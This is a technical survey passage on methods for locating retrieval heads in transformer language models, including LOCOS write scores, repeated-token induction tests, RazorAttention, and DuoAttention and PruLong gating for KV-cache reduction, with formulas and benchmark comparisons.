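Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the method that Gema and colleagues propose, includes the head's output. It uses the fact that this output is a sum with one term, aⱼW_O vⱼ, for each position j that the head reads. If u is the stored vector with which the model scores the correct answer token, the contribution of position j to that score is

φⱼ = aⱼ · (u · W_O vⱼ)

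The first factor is the head's attention to position j, and the second is how far each unit of that attention pushes the model toward the answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, head B's second factor is its contribution divided by its attention weight, or 1.3 / 0.08 = 16.25. Head A's second factor is about zero because its output is perpendicular to the vector for "Yuki".

A large contribution from the needle isn't enough to identify a retrieval head, because some heads push the same token wherever they read. LOCOS therefore subtracts what an equally long stretch of ordinary context would contribute. For a needle of n tokens in a context of N tokens,

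LOCOS = Σ φⱼ over the needle − n / (N − n) · Σ φⱼ over all other positions

Gema and colleagues average this score over every correct answer token in the tests that the model passes. They keep negative scores unchanged because these identify heads whose support for the answer comes disproportionately from text outside the needle.

They illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers for head 1 of layer 16 in Qwen3-8B. The needle takes up 12 tokens of a 3,000-token context, and the answer is again "Yuki". The needle's tokens contribute 4.7 in total and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure becomes 12 / 2,988 × 58.3 = 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

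In this example, the rest of the context adds over twelve times as much to the score of "Yuki" as the needle does, yet it hardly affects the result. LOCOS subtracts a smaller share of this contribution as the context gets longer. A high score therefore means that a needle token contributes much more than an average token, but the needle may still provide only a small part of the head's support for the answer.

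LOCOS also doesn't account for a head's effect on wrong answers. If a head raises "Yuki" and a rival name by the same amount, it scores well without helping the model choose between them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026), a study of how a small model weighs evidence, avoids this by replacing u with the difference between the vectors of two candidate answers. A head that raises both equally then scores zero.

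### How non-literal is the test?

Gema and colleagues ran LOCOS on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, using contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tests came from *NOLIMA* (2025), a benchmark whose questions share as few words as possible with their needles. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

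NoLiMa removes the overlap between the question and the needle, but the needle still contains the answer, "Yuki". A head could still copy the name directly once other parts of the model had found the right sentence.

It could also get the name from "Opera House". "Yuki" comes earlier in the sentence, so earlier layers can add information about her to the vectors of later words. A head that attends to the building can then write the name of the person who lives beside it. LOCOS can detect this kind of retrieval, which the copy score misses.

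When Gema and colleagues computed the copy score on NoLiMa, the best head averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.97 on ordinary needle tests. They attribute the drop to heads attending to words other than the answer. The scoring formula may also contribute, because it divides by the length of the needle and the answer in NoLiMa is just a name. If they kept that division, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score 1/12, or about 0.08. The drop therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much retrieval is non-literal.

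### When LOCOS agrees with the simpler scores

Gema and colleagues show that LOCOS reduces to simpler scores under certain conditions. The first reduction applies to a head that pushes equally hard toward the answer from every position. If u · W_O vⱼ has the same value c for all j, then

LOCOS = c · [attention to the needle − n / (N − n) · attention elsewhere]

For such a head, LOCOS is c times a contrast in attention mass. Ranking several heads by attention alone would give the same order as LOCOS only if c were also positive and similar for all of them.

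LOCOS reduces to attention mass exactly when a head writes the same amount, c, toward the answer from every position. Because attention weights sum to one, such a head adds c to the answer's score wherever it attends, so its attention makes no difference to the answer. Gema and colleagues say that literal-copy heads meet this condition, but a copying head writes "orange" when it reads "orange" and something else when it reads "best". A more realistic justification for attention mass is that different heads sometimes write similar amounts toward the answer per unit of attention to the needle, and little toward it from elsewhere. Ranking heads by attention would then be roughly right.

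The second reduction is to the copy score, and it requires three things:

1. The head writes the vector of the token it reads, as a pure copying head would.
2. The vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so writing one token doesn't raise the score of another.
3. Nearly all of the head's attention is on a single position.

If the answer token also rarely occurs outside the needle, the heads with a positive LOCOS at a given step are nearly the same ones that pass the copy test. The copy test then approximates LOCOS, but records only whether a head contributed, not how much. This helps explain why such a crude count works well on literal needles.

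Non-literal retrieval breaks the first of these conditions because head B reads "Eiffel Tower" but writes "Yuki". It also breaks the attention-mass condition because the head writes "Yuki" from the needle, not from unrelated text.

### What happens in later layers

LOCOS compares a head's output directly with the answer's vector, as if the rest of the model left that output unchanged. Gema and colleagues call this the direct-path assumption and list three ways it fails. The model rescales its final vector before scoring tokens, later attention heads can amplify or cancel the head's output, and later MLPs can transform it. For example, if a head writes something like "the person who lives by the opera house" and a later MLP turns that into "Yuki", LOCOS would give the head little or no credit.

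The assumption should be least accurate for early layers, which could bias LOCOS toward late ones. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the ten KV heads with the highest LOCOS averages are in layers 29 to 34. *DySCO* reports that the heads QRscore selects in the same model are in layers 17 to 20. This difference may arise because middle layers locate the passage and late layers produce the answer. Alternatively, LOCOS may miss useful heads in the middle layers because many later layers still process their output.

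To check for such a bias, Gema and colleagues used a tuned lens, a linear map trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output from the vector at that layer. If A is the lens matrix for the head's layer, the corrected contribution is

φⱼ = aⱼ · (u · A W_O vⱼ)

The lens also adds a constant, but it is the same at every position, so it disappears when LOCOS subtracts the ordinary context. According to Gema and colleagues, the lens can account for rescaling and for what later attention heads do, but not for the nonlinear effects of MLPs. Even for attention, a linear map is only an approximation, because an early head can change where a later head attends, and that effect passes through a softmax.

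They applied the lens to Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 35 to 60 both with and without it. Two heads in layer 11 appeared only with the lens, so the direct-path version probably misses some early heads. For Qwen3-8B, they tried a more direct test, inserting one head's output from a run with the needle into one without the needle. The ten most effective heads were again in the later part of the model, although only two were also in the LOCOS top ten.

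The clearest evidence against LOCOS also came from Gemma-3-27B. As a control, Gema and colleagues ranked heads by attention alone, with the same subtraction of ordinary context, and then disabled the top heads from each ranking. Disabling the LOCOS heads did more damage in three of the six models, and the two rankings performed about equally well in two others. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads reduced the score to 0.369 with the LOCOS ranking but to 0.118 with the attention ranking.

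If the direct-path assumption caused the exception, the lens should have fixed it. When Gema and colleagues disabled many heads, the lens closed much of the gap, but disabling only the few heads it ranked highest did less damage than disabling those chosen by ordinary LOCOS. They conclude that the assumption does not cleanly explain the exception. In this model, attention carries information about which heads matter that neither version of the write score captures consistently. Gema and colleagues still consider LOCOS the more reliable choice across models.

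Another reason for doubt is that several of the top LOCOS heads in Gemma-3-12B are in the first layer. Gema and colleagues suggest that these may be errors caused by the direct path, or that the heads may really contribute but other heads can replace them. They can hardly be non-literal retrieval heads, because no information has moved between positions before the first attention layer, so the vector at "Opera House" cannot yet contain anything about Yuki.

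Li and colleagues warn that a head's write score can differ from its true effect because of the final rescaling and later layers. One way to limit such errors is to use the score only for a first selection. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, they used it to shortlist 192 heads and then tested the effect of intervening on them.

### Tracing an answer back through the model

Another method, AttnLRP, works backward from the answer, distributing the output token's score layer by layer over the components that produced it. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score heads. A head's share is called its relevance, and one backward pass gives the relevance of every head. Unlike LOCOS, AttnLRP follows a head's output through the later layers, including the MLPs, although it needs approximate rules for their nonlinear steps.

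Kahardipraja and colleagues use relevance scores to separate heads that rely on the context from heads that rely on what the model learned in training. In one example, the context says Mike Tyson was a firefighter. If the model answers "firefighter", it must have used the context, whereas "boxer" comes from memory. They compute each head's positive relevance for answers taken from altered contexts like this one, then subtract its positive relevance for correct answers given without context. The 100 heads with the highest differences are *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are *parametric heads*. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group is just under 10% of all heads.

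Many in-context heads process the question instead of fetching the answer. The two kinds can be distinguished by tracing relevance back to the words each head attends to. Heads with the most relevance on the question are task heads, and heads with the most on the answer's words in the context are retrieval heads. Relevance on the question peaks in the middle layers and relevance on the answer peaks later, which fits the idea that the model determines what to retrieve before it generates the answer.

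This last step again depends on the answer appearing in the context, since otherwise there are no answer words to trace relevance to. In the tenant's dog example, the method could still identify in-context heads, but finding which of them retrieved the clause would require a label for the relevant passage. Keeping only positive relevance also excludes heads that matter because they suppress a wrong answer, such as a head that stops the model from outputting "boxer".

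## Probing heads with repeated random tokens

Copy scores, attention scores and write scores all require a question and an answer at a known place in the text. A simpler test, which requires neither, is to give the model a block of random tokens twice in a row and measure which heads attend from the second copy to the matching place in the first. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this test in *RazorAttention* to decide which heads should keep their full KV cache. Their approach assumes that the heads that continue a repeated sequence are the same heads that find answers in a long document.

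### The induction pattern

If a story mentions "Marta Kovacs" and later says "Marta" again, "Kovacs" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head finds the earlier "Marta", attends to the word after it and makes the model more likely to predict that word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022).

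In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues had described a year earlier, two heads do this together. A previous-token head in an early layer adds information to the vector at "Kovacs" that the token before it was "Marta". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Marta" matches that information, so the head attends to "Kovacs".

The only way to predict the next token in a random sequence is to find the earlier copy, whereas in a real story other clues might also point to "Kovacs". The table shows the test on a block of four tokens, "lamp river seven coat", repeated once. The echo position is the earlier copy of the current token, and the induction position is the token after that copy. The attention weights are for a hypothetical head.

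| Position | Current token | Echo position | Attention there | Induction position | Attention there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 1 (lamp) | 0.1 | 2 (river) | 0.8 |
| 6 | river | 2 (river) | 0.2 | 3 (seven) | 0.6 |
| 7 | seven | 3 (seven) | 0.1 | 4 (coat) | 0.7 |
| 8 | coat | 4 (coat) | 0.2 | none in the first block | not counted |

The head's induction score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.7, and its echo score is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.15. For a block of N tokens, where a_{t,j} is the attention from position t to position j,

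induction score = 1 / (N − 1) · Σ a_{t, t−N+1}, for t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

echo score = 1 / N · Σ a_{t, t−N}, for t from N + 1 to 2N

Researchers average the scores over many random sequences. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses 1,000 sequences with blocks of 50 tokens. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 40 sequences with blocks of the same length, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses blocks of 1,000 tokens.

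According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, though some score as high as 0.98.

Many researchers call the induction score the prefix-matching score, but *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses that name for the echo score, which measures attention to the earlier copy itself. The imaginary head above would have a prefix-matching score of 0.7 under one definition and 0.15 under the other.

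### How RazorAttention selects heads

Tang and colleagues generate about 2,500 random tokens and repeat them four times to make an input of 10,000 tokens. They keep the full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. They do not specify how they score a token in the fourth block, where each token has three earlier copies.

All other heads keep only the first four tokens plus the most recent 4,000 tokens or the most recent fifth of the input, whichever is larger. Tang and colleagues replace the dropped tokens with one "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the dropped keys and values. With 15% of heads keeping the full cache and the other 85% keeping about a fifth of it, the cache for inputs longer than 20,000 tokens shrinks to about 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of its full size. In Llama-3-8B, if any query head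 in a group qualifies, all the query heads in that group keep the full cache.

To test whether the selection matters, the researchers limited some heads to the latest 4,000 tokens and asked questions from MultiFieldQA-en, a set of questions about long documents. The model scored 46.94% with the full cache and 40.81% with every head limited. Keeping the full cache for the selected heads raised the score to 45.48%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Keeping it for randomly chosen heads instead did not improve the score, which was 40.7%. The heads identified with random tokens therefore also matter for questions about real text.

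Tang and colleagues then varied how many induction heads they kept in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, always keeping the 1% of echo heads. On needle tests, the model scored 69.54% when they kept the top 5% of heads by induction score, 78.40% with 8%, 84.55% with 11% and 86.59% with 14%, compared with 87.05% with the full cache. The last few percent of heads added little, but the top 5% alone were clearly not enough.

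Tang and colleagues report that adding the top 1% of echo heads, only about ten heads in a model with 1,024, significantly improved retrieval in Llama-2-7B-80K. They suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads, citing Olsson and colleagues.

The standard circuit doesn't support this explanation very well, because its induction head depends on a previous-token head, which attends one position back and so works well with a small cache. Echo heads could support a different circuit, in which they pass on the location of the earlier copy and another head attends to the position after it. To test this, an experimenter could disable the echo heads and check whether the induction heads still attend to the right token.

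Echo heads may also help more directly. In the usual needle test, the question repeats words from the needle, such as "San Francisco", so a head that attends from those words to the same words in the haystack has found the needle. If this is why echo heads matter, they should matter less on a test like NoLiMa, where the question and the needle share few words.

A useful control would also add another 1% of *induction* heads instead of echo heads. In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, increasing the share of heads from 11% to 14% added about 0.7 points per extra 1%. A much larger gain from the same number of echo heads would show that echo heads contribute something different.

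### What random tokens leave out

The test doesn't require the experimenter to write questions, label passages or wait for the model to generate an answer. The sequence is random, so the model can't have memorized it in training, and there is no question for the model to misinterpret. One pass over the input gives both scores for every head.

Some methods need no input at all. Tang and colleagues also studied models with ALiBi, which encodes position by reducing a head's attention scores in proportion to distance. Each head has its own rate of reduction, so they could use its weights to calculate a limit on how far back it can usefully attend. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) sorts heads by the geometry of their query and key weights.

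But many versions of the repeated-token test are far too short to show anything about long contexts. With a block of 50 tokens, the induction position is always 49 tokens back. A head limited to a window of 1,000 recent tokens could get a perfect score, and so could a head that always attends 49 tokens back, whatever token is there. Longer blocks of varying length would rule out both. Tang and colleagues use blocks of 2,500 tokens, which are long enough to rule out a head with a short window but are still a small fraction of the length of a 100,000-token document.

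The length of the random sequences is easier to fix than their lack of meaning. In the example of the tenant's dog, no token in the question matches the clause, and a head that connects the two may have nothing to connect in a random sequence. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes heads that follow a sentence through its translation into another language, even when the word order changes, and points out that scores on repeated random tokens can't reveal this ability.

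*Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random text with a real document. It inserts the same passage near the beginning and at the end, then adds up each head's attention from the later copy to the earlier one. The paper reports that a single document is enough to rank the heads. The distance between the copies is realistic, but a head still only has to match identical passages.

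### Does the selection work on real questions?

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeated-token ranking on four Qwen3 models. It limited the lowest-ranked heads to the latest 1,024 tokens and ran two groups of tests: needle tests with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and LongBench plus a set of math problems. LongBench is a collection of tasks that includes questions about long documents. The table shows the results with 75% of heads limited, next to a baseline that limits 75% of *layers* at random.

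| Model | Needle: full attention | Needle: repeated tokens | Needle: random layers | LongBench: full attention | LongBench: repeated tokens | LongBench: random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.7 | 47.8 | 12.7 | 45.4 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 64.9 | 12.8 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6 | 71.3 | 17.1 | 58.4 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 37.2 | 15.0 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 15.6 |

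The ranking does far better than chance on needle tests, but on LongBench it beats random layers by only two or three points in three models and does worse than random layers in the smallest model. This would make sense if the test finds heads that copy text but misses other heads needed for the LongBench tasks.

Ghaddar and colleagues' own method, which searches for a good combination of heads, also did poorly on LongBench, reaching only 38.0 in the 14B model. With half of the heads limited, the repeated-token ranking clearly beat random layers in the two larger models (45.6 against 37.6, and 30.5 against 18.3) but was slightly worse in the two smaller ones.

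These losses are much larger than those Tang and colleagues report. On LongBench, their Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 34.86 with RazorAttention and 35.44 with the full cache. But they gave the limited heads at least 4,000 recent tokens and a compensation token, so a misclassified head lost less. A good score for RazorAttention as a whole is therefore weak evidence that its list of heads is right.

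Scores on some tasks can also fall much more than the average. When Zhou and colleagues ran RazorAttention on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, again keeping 15% of heads, the model's LongBench average fell only from 53.80 to 52.98. But its score fell from 54.64 to 50.92 on HotpotQA and from 38.30 to 29.15 on MuSiQue, both of which contain questions that require several facts. Hanlin Tang, the first author of *RazorAttention*, also led this project.

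### Copying tokens and copying words

A model can repeat a passage by copying each token in turn or by taking the meaning of a word and writing the word again. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that different heads handle each method.

Researchers distinguished the heads by changing the heads' outputs. To find token-copying heads, they gave a model a random token sequence twice, with the end of the second copy removed. They also ran it on a corrupted version whose first half contained different tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run and measured how much more probable the correct next token became.

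The test for concept-copying heads ends the sequence with a name or phrase of several tokens and measures the probability of its second token rather than its first. A head that makes the second token more likely before the model has reached the first is probably copying the phrase as a whole.

Token-copying and concept-copying heads attend to different tokens of a word. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept-copying heads attend to "ane", where the model has read the whole word. An induction score counts only the first kind of attention. The copy score also omits the second kind, since it doesn't count a head that attends to "ane" while the model writes "window".

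Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head in Llama-2-7B and gave it lists of ten words to copy or transform. Without its top token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without its top concept-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words with either kind of head disabled. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence word for word, it wrote a paraphrase. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

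Feucht and colleagues' results are the best evidence against treating the repeated-token test as a general test for retrieval. A random sequence contains no words for concept-copying heads to copy, so the test may rank these heads low even though translation depends on them. However, the experiments used short lists, so they don't by themselves show that the same heads find facts in a long document.

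They also measured how well attention predicts a head's effect by comparing the two causal scores with attention scores that give more weight to positions with large value vectors. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the next token had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-copying effect, and attention to the end of a word had a correlation of 0.44 with the concept-copying effect. The first correlation means that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in the token-copying effect. The induction score is therefore a useful guide to which heads copy tokens, but it will rank some of them incorrectly.

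### Correlated scores and different heads

Two scores that tend to rise together can still produce very different lists of heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. If a prompt gives the examples "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "big", a function-vector head helps convey that the task is to give the opposite.

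To score these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced a head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They took the top 2% of heads by each score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five.

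Yet in most models, the heads on each list ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of about 50 to 100, while the top 2% ends at rank 20. The lists barely overlap partly because they are so short.

The same effect could explain why RazorAttention needs so many heads. A head at the 90th percentile for induction is left out of a top 5% list but included in a top 14% list. So some of the heads that Tang and colleagues added when they extended their list may be useful for a reason other than induction, and be on the list only because the scores are correlated.

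In earlier work on learning from examples, disabling induction heads seemed to make models worse at it. Yin and Steinhardt found that much of this damage came from heads that also scored well as function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads when the researchers left the top function-vector heads intact. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for long documents, which would disable induction heads while sparing those with high copy scores.

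### Are induction heads and retrieval heads the same?

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identify both "symbolic induction heads" and "retrieval heads" in Llama-3-70B, but they use both terms in their own way, so their findings don't answer this question. Their prompts contain patterns such as "cat dog cat" and "sun map sun", followed by "pen cup", which the model should complete with "pen". Symbolic induction heads determine that the first item comes next, and retrieval heads then fetch the word "pen" from a few tokens back.

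Yang and colleagues found that these two groups were largely separate. They also used the repeated-token test to compare symbolic induction heads with ordinary induction heads, and found a correlation of only 0.13. These results show that the word "induction" covers several abilities. However, the study did not compare ordinary induction heads with retrieval heads of either kind, so it does not show whether the repeated-token test would find the heads that pass Wu and colleagues' copying test.

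No published study appears to report the overlap between the top heads by induction score and by copy score in the same model. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) comes closest. It identifies retrieval heads in three distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 with Wu and colleagues' code, and induction heads in the same models with a standard software tool and short prompts such as "one two three one two three". Bayram says that the two kinds of heads need not coincide, but did not measure the overlap.

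Induction heads and retrieval heads probably overlap at least partly, because continuing a partly copied needle raises an induction head's copy score. The two groups are also similar in size. About 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B have an induction score of at least 0.3, and Wu and colleagues found that about 3% to 6% of heads in their models had a copy score above 0.1. But these thresholds are arbitrary, and groups of similar size can still contain different heads.

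Tang and colleagues' needle tests suggest that the heads with high induction scores are far from a perfect match for the heads that copy the needle. When only 5% of heads, chosen by induction score, kept their full cache, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 17.5 points lower than when all heads did. The loss should have been smaller if these were the same heads that copy the needle, unless needle tests also depend on many heads that don't copy.

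Comparing the two tests directly would take little work because the code for both is public. The comparison should use a random string as the answer and score its first token separately, since induction heads can't get that token right by continuing a partly written answer. If the heads with high induction scores copied only the later tokens, that would suggest the repeated-token test identifies heads that can continue a retrieval but not start it.

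## Learning which heads need the whole context

Copy scores and induction scores measure where a head attends. A developer who uses them to save memory has to assume that heads with low scores don't need distant tokens. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues test this assumption directly. They define retrieval heads as those that significantly change the model's output when limited to streaming attention.

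Xiao and colleagues attach a gate to every head and train all the gates at once. Restricting heads one at a time would take a separate run for every head, and it would not measure the effect of restricting many heads together, which a developer has to do to save memory.

### How the gates work

Each gate is a number α between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of a head's output:

output = α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (streaming attention)

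If one coordinate of the output is 8 with full attention and 2 with streaming attention, a gate of 0.75 gives 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. At a gate of 1 the head works normally, and at 0 it uses only streaming attention. During training, streaming attention covers the first 128 tokens and the latest 256, so a head with a gate of 0 can't use the tokens in between.

Each KV head has one gate, so Llama-2-7B has 1,024 gates and Llama-3-8B has 256. All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates, not the model's weights.

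Ordinary text is poorly suited to this training because a model can predict most words from the few before them. Xiao and colleagues therefore take long texts from BookSum, a dataset of books, and insert ten random 32-word passkeys into each. At the end of the text, the model has to recite all ten. The researchers run the model once with full attention and once with the gates. The error is the squared difference between the two runs' final hidden states, the vectors that come out of the last layer, summed over the passkey tokens in the answer.

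With this error alone, every gate could simply stay at 1. The researchers therefore add an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of all the gates:

loss = squared error + λ · Σ α, with λ = 0.05

Training lowers a gate if doing so reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Training runs for 2,000 steps with one text per step, which takes several hours on eight GPUs.

The passkeys influence which heads keep high gates. As in the copying test, an induction head can continue an answer once the model has written part of it, so the model has to find a new place in the text only for the first of each passkey's 32 words. Training therefore mostly rewards word-for-word copying, although copying isn't part of the definition of a retrieval head.

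### A toy case with one gate

A toy model with a single head shows what the penalty does. Suppose the head's full and streaming outputs differ by d, and the rest of the model passes this difference on unchanged. A gate of α removes a share α of the difference, so the remaining error is (1 − α)d and the loss is

(1 − α)²d² + λα

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − α)d² = λ. Since a gate can't be negative,

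α = max(0, 1 − λ / (2d²))

| Difference d | Gate at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 |

The penalty therefore closes the gate completely when d² is at most λ/2. For λ = 0.05, this happens when d is about 0.16 or less. A head whose gate closes can still use distant tokens, but not enough to justify the penalty.

The figure of 0.16 applies only to the toy case because it depends on how the researchers scale the error. *ZIGZAGATTENTION* (Liu, Zhang and Song, 2025), a method that builds on these gates, averages the same error over the dimensions of the hidden state. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the difference vector would then need a length of about 10 to keep the gate open.

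In the toy case, λ doesn't affect the order of the heads above the threshold, since a larger d always gives a larger gate. But real gates interact. If two heads each make a difference of 0.12 in the same direction, either one alone would get a gate of 0. Together they leave an error of (2 − α₁ − α₂) × 0.12, and the loss is lowest when their gates add up to about 0.26, however that total is split between them.

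If the differences point in opposite directions, they cancel when both heads stream. Both gates can then fall to 0 without causing any error, even if each head matters a lot on its own. A gate therefore measures how much a head needs distant tokens given how the other heads attend.

### What a high gate shows

A high gate value is good evidence that the model needs the head to attend to distant tokens to produce its usual output on the training task. It doesn't show that the head copies anything, since the head might only help a later head find the right passage.

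The head may not focus on any particular passage. Suppose it gives 0.0001 of its attention to each of 5,000 distant tokens, or half of its attention in total. If the head can no longer attend to those tokens, the softmax doubles the weights on the rest. The output could change a great deal, even though the head was only averaging over the text.

A low gate doesn't rule out retrieval either, because the head may retrieve something that reciting passkeys doesn't require.

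### Choosing how many heads to keep

In deployment, each head must use either full attention or streaming attention, because a head with a gate of 0.5 would still need its whole cache. Xiao and colleagues choose what share of heads keep full attention, then set the cut-off at the matching quantile of the gate values. They chose 25% of heads for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, which uses multi-head attention, and 50% of KV heads for a long-context version of Llama-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention. These shares are memory budgets, so they are not directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' count of heads above a copy score of 0.1.

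The table shows average scores on the 21 tasks of LongBench. In the last column, every head uses streaming attention, with the same total cache size as the gated model.

| Model | Share of heads with full attention | Normal model | Heads chosen by gates | Same memory, recent tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, long-context | 50% | 40.08 | 40.21 | 32.26 |
| Llama-2-7B-32K | 25% | 37.52 | 34.49 | 27.80 |

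The 50% budget cost nothing on average, but the 25% budget cost three points. On MultiFieldQA-en, Llama-2-7B-32K fell from 33.95 to 25.49.

These tests also restrict the streaming heads less than the training does. The model reads its input in chunks of 32,000 tokens, and a streaming head can attend to everything in the current chunk. If the input fits in one chunk, the streaming heads lose access to distant tokens only while the model processes the last 50 input tokens, which Xiao and colleagues treat as if the model had generated them, and while it generates the answer. A head could therefore do important long-range work while the model reads the document and still look dispensable in this test.

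Liu and colleagues reuse the gate values but make each layer entirely full or entirely streaming, which avoids running two kinds of attention in one layer. They choose the layers by adding up the gates of the heads that would have to change type. With half of the layers streaming, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.44 on LongBench, compared with 39.45 for the original selection and 39.78 for the normal model. The one-point drop from the original selection suggests that, when half of the attention stays full, many heads can be misassigned with little effect on the average. Scores on individual tasks changed more. On 2WikiMQA, where answers combine facts from several documents, the score fell from 29.9 with the original selection to 23.61, while on a code-completion task it rose from 39.5 to 44.7.

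### Gates against attention profiling

Xiao and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to compare gates with attention profiling, which selects heads by their attention patterns. They used the same passkey texts for both methods. To test the selections, they hid an eight-word passkey at 100 depths in a 30,000-word text and counted exact matches. They also ran MMLU, a set of exam questions with short inputs.

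They report that the gates did significantly better than profiling, and that training the gates on passkeys worked significantly better than training them to predict every token of ordinary text. The gates were also less accurate when streaming attention included only the sinks or only the recent tokens during training.

The comparison with profiling somewhat favors the gates, because the test is a shorter version of the task that trained them. It also doesn't fully test RazorAttention, which Xiao and colleagues name as an example of profiling, because RazorAttention's probe uses repeated random tokens instead of passkeys. Still, at least for passkey retrieval, the result supports their main point that attention patterns are an incomplete guide to which heads can stream.

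### Training on the next token

Final hidden states contain more than the model needs to predict the next token, so a gate can stay open to preserve something that has no effect on the prediction. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, avoid this by training on the prediction itself. Their method, PruLong, differs from DuoAttention in four ways:

- It minimizes the ordinary next-token loss of the model with gates.
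- It trains on long natural texts such as books and code repositories.
- It samples gates that are usually exactly 0 or 1, which reduces the mismatch between training and deployment.
- It steers the share of streaming heads toward a chosen target, instead of applying a fixed penalty and choosing the share afterward.

Bhaskar and colleagues compare methods by their KV footprint, which is the number of keys and values stored, summed over every step, as a fraction of the total for full attention. They then interpolate between the settings they tested to estimate the smallest footprint at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keeps 90% of its normal score.

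| Task | DuoAttention | PruLong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of exact facts | 58% | 46% |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 49% | 37% |
| Re-ranking search results | 69% | 61% |
| Learning from many examples | 49% | 38% |
| Questions about long documents | 60% | 49% |
| Summaries | 63% | 59% |
| Extracting data from web pages | 87% | 83% |
| Travel planning | 91% | 93% |

PruLong needs less memory than DuoAttention on every task except travel planning, where neither method saves much. The percentage memory footprint is larger than the percentage of heads with full attention, because a streaming head still holds the current chunk of 32,000 tokens. For inputs of roughly 100,000 to 128,000 tokens, I estimate that PruLong's 46% footprint on recall corresponds to full attention in 20% to 30% of heads, and DuoAttention's 58% footprint to full attention in about 40%.

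To find out why PruLong does better, the researchers swapped the two methods' training data. They used streaming attention in 70% of heads and reduced the chunks to 8,000 tokens, which made the test stricter.

| Training | Recall | Questions with retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 0.9 | 22.0 |
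| DuoAttention, natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 2.1 | 43.0 |
| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 1.8 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 7.6 | 38.0 |

Training on natural text made DuoAttention worse at recall but greatly improved PruLong. Training DuoAttention this way for four times as long barely changed its recall score. The better kind of training text therefore depends on the training method, so Xiao and colleagues' preference for passkeys doesn't hold generally.

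Both methods did much better at travel planning when trained on natural text, which fits the concern that training on passkeys identifies heads for a narrow task. With natural text, DuoAttention beat PruLong at travel planning despite far worse recall. Recall and travel planning probably depend on partly different heads.

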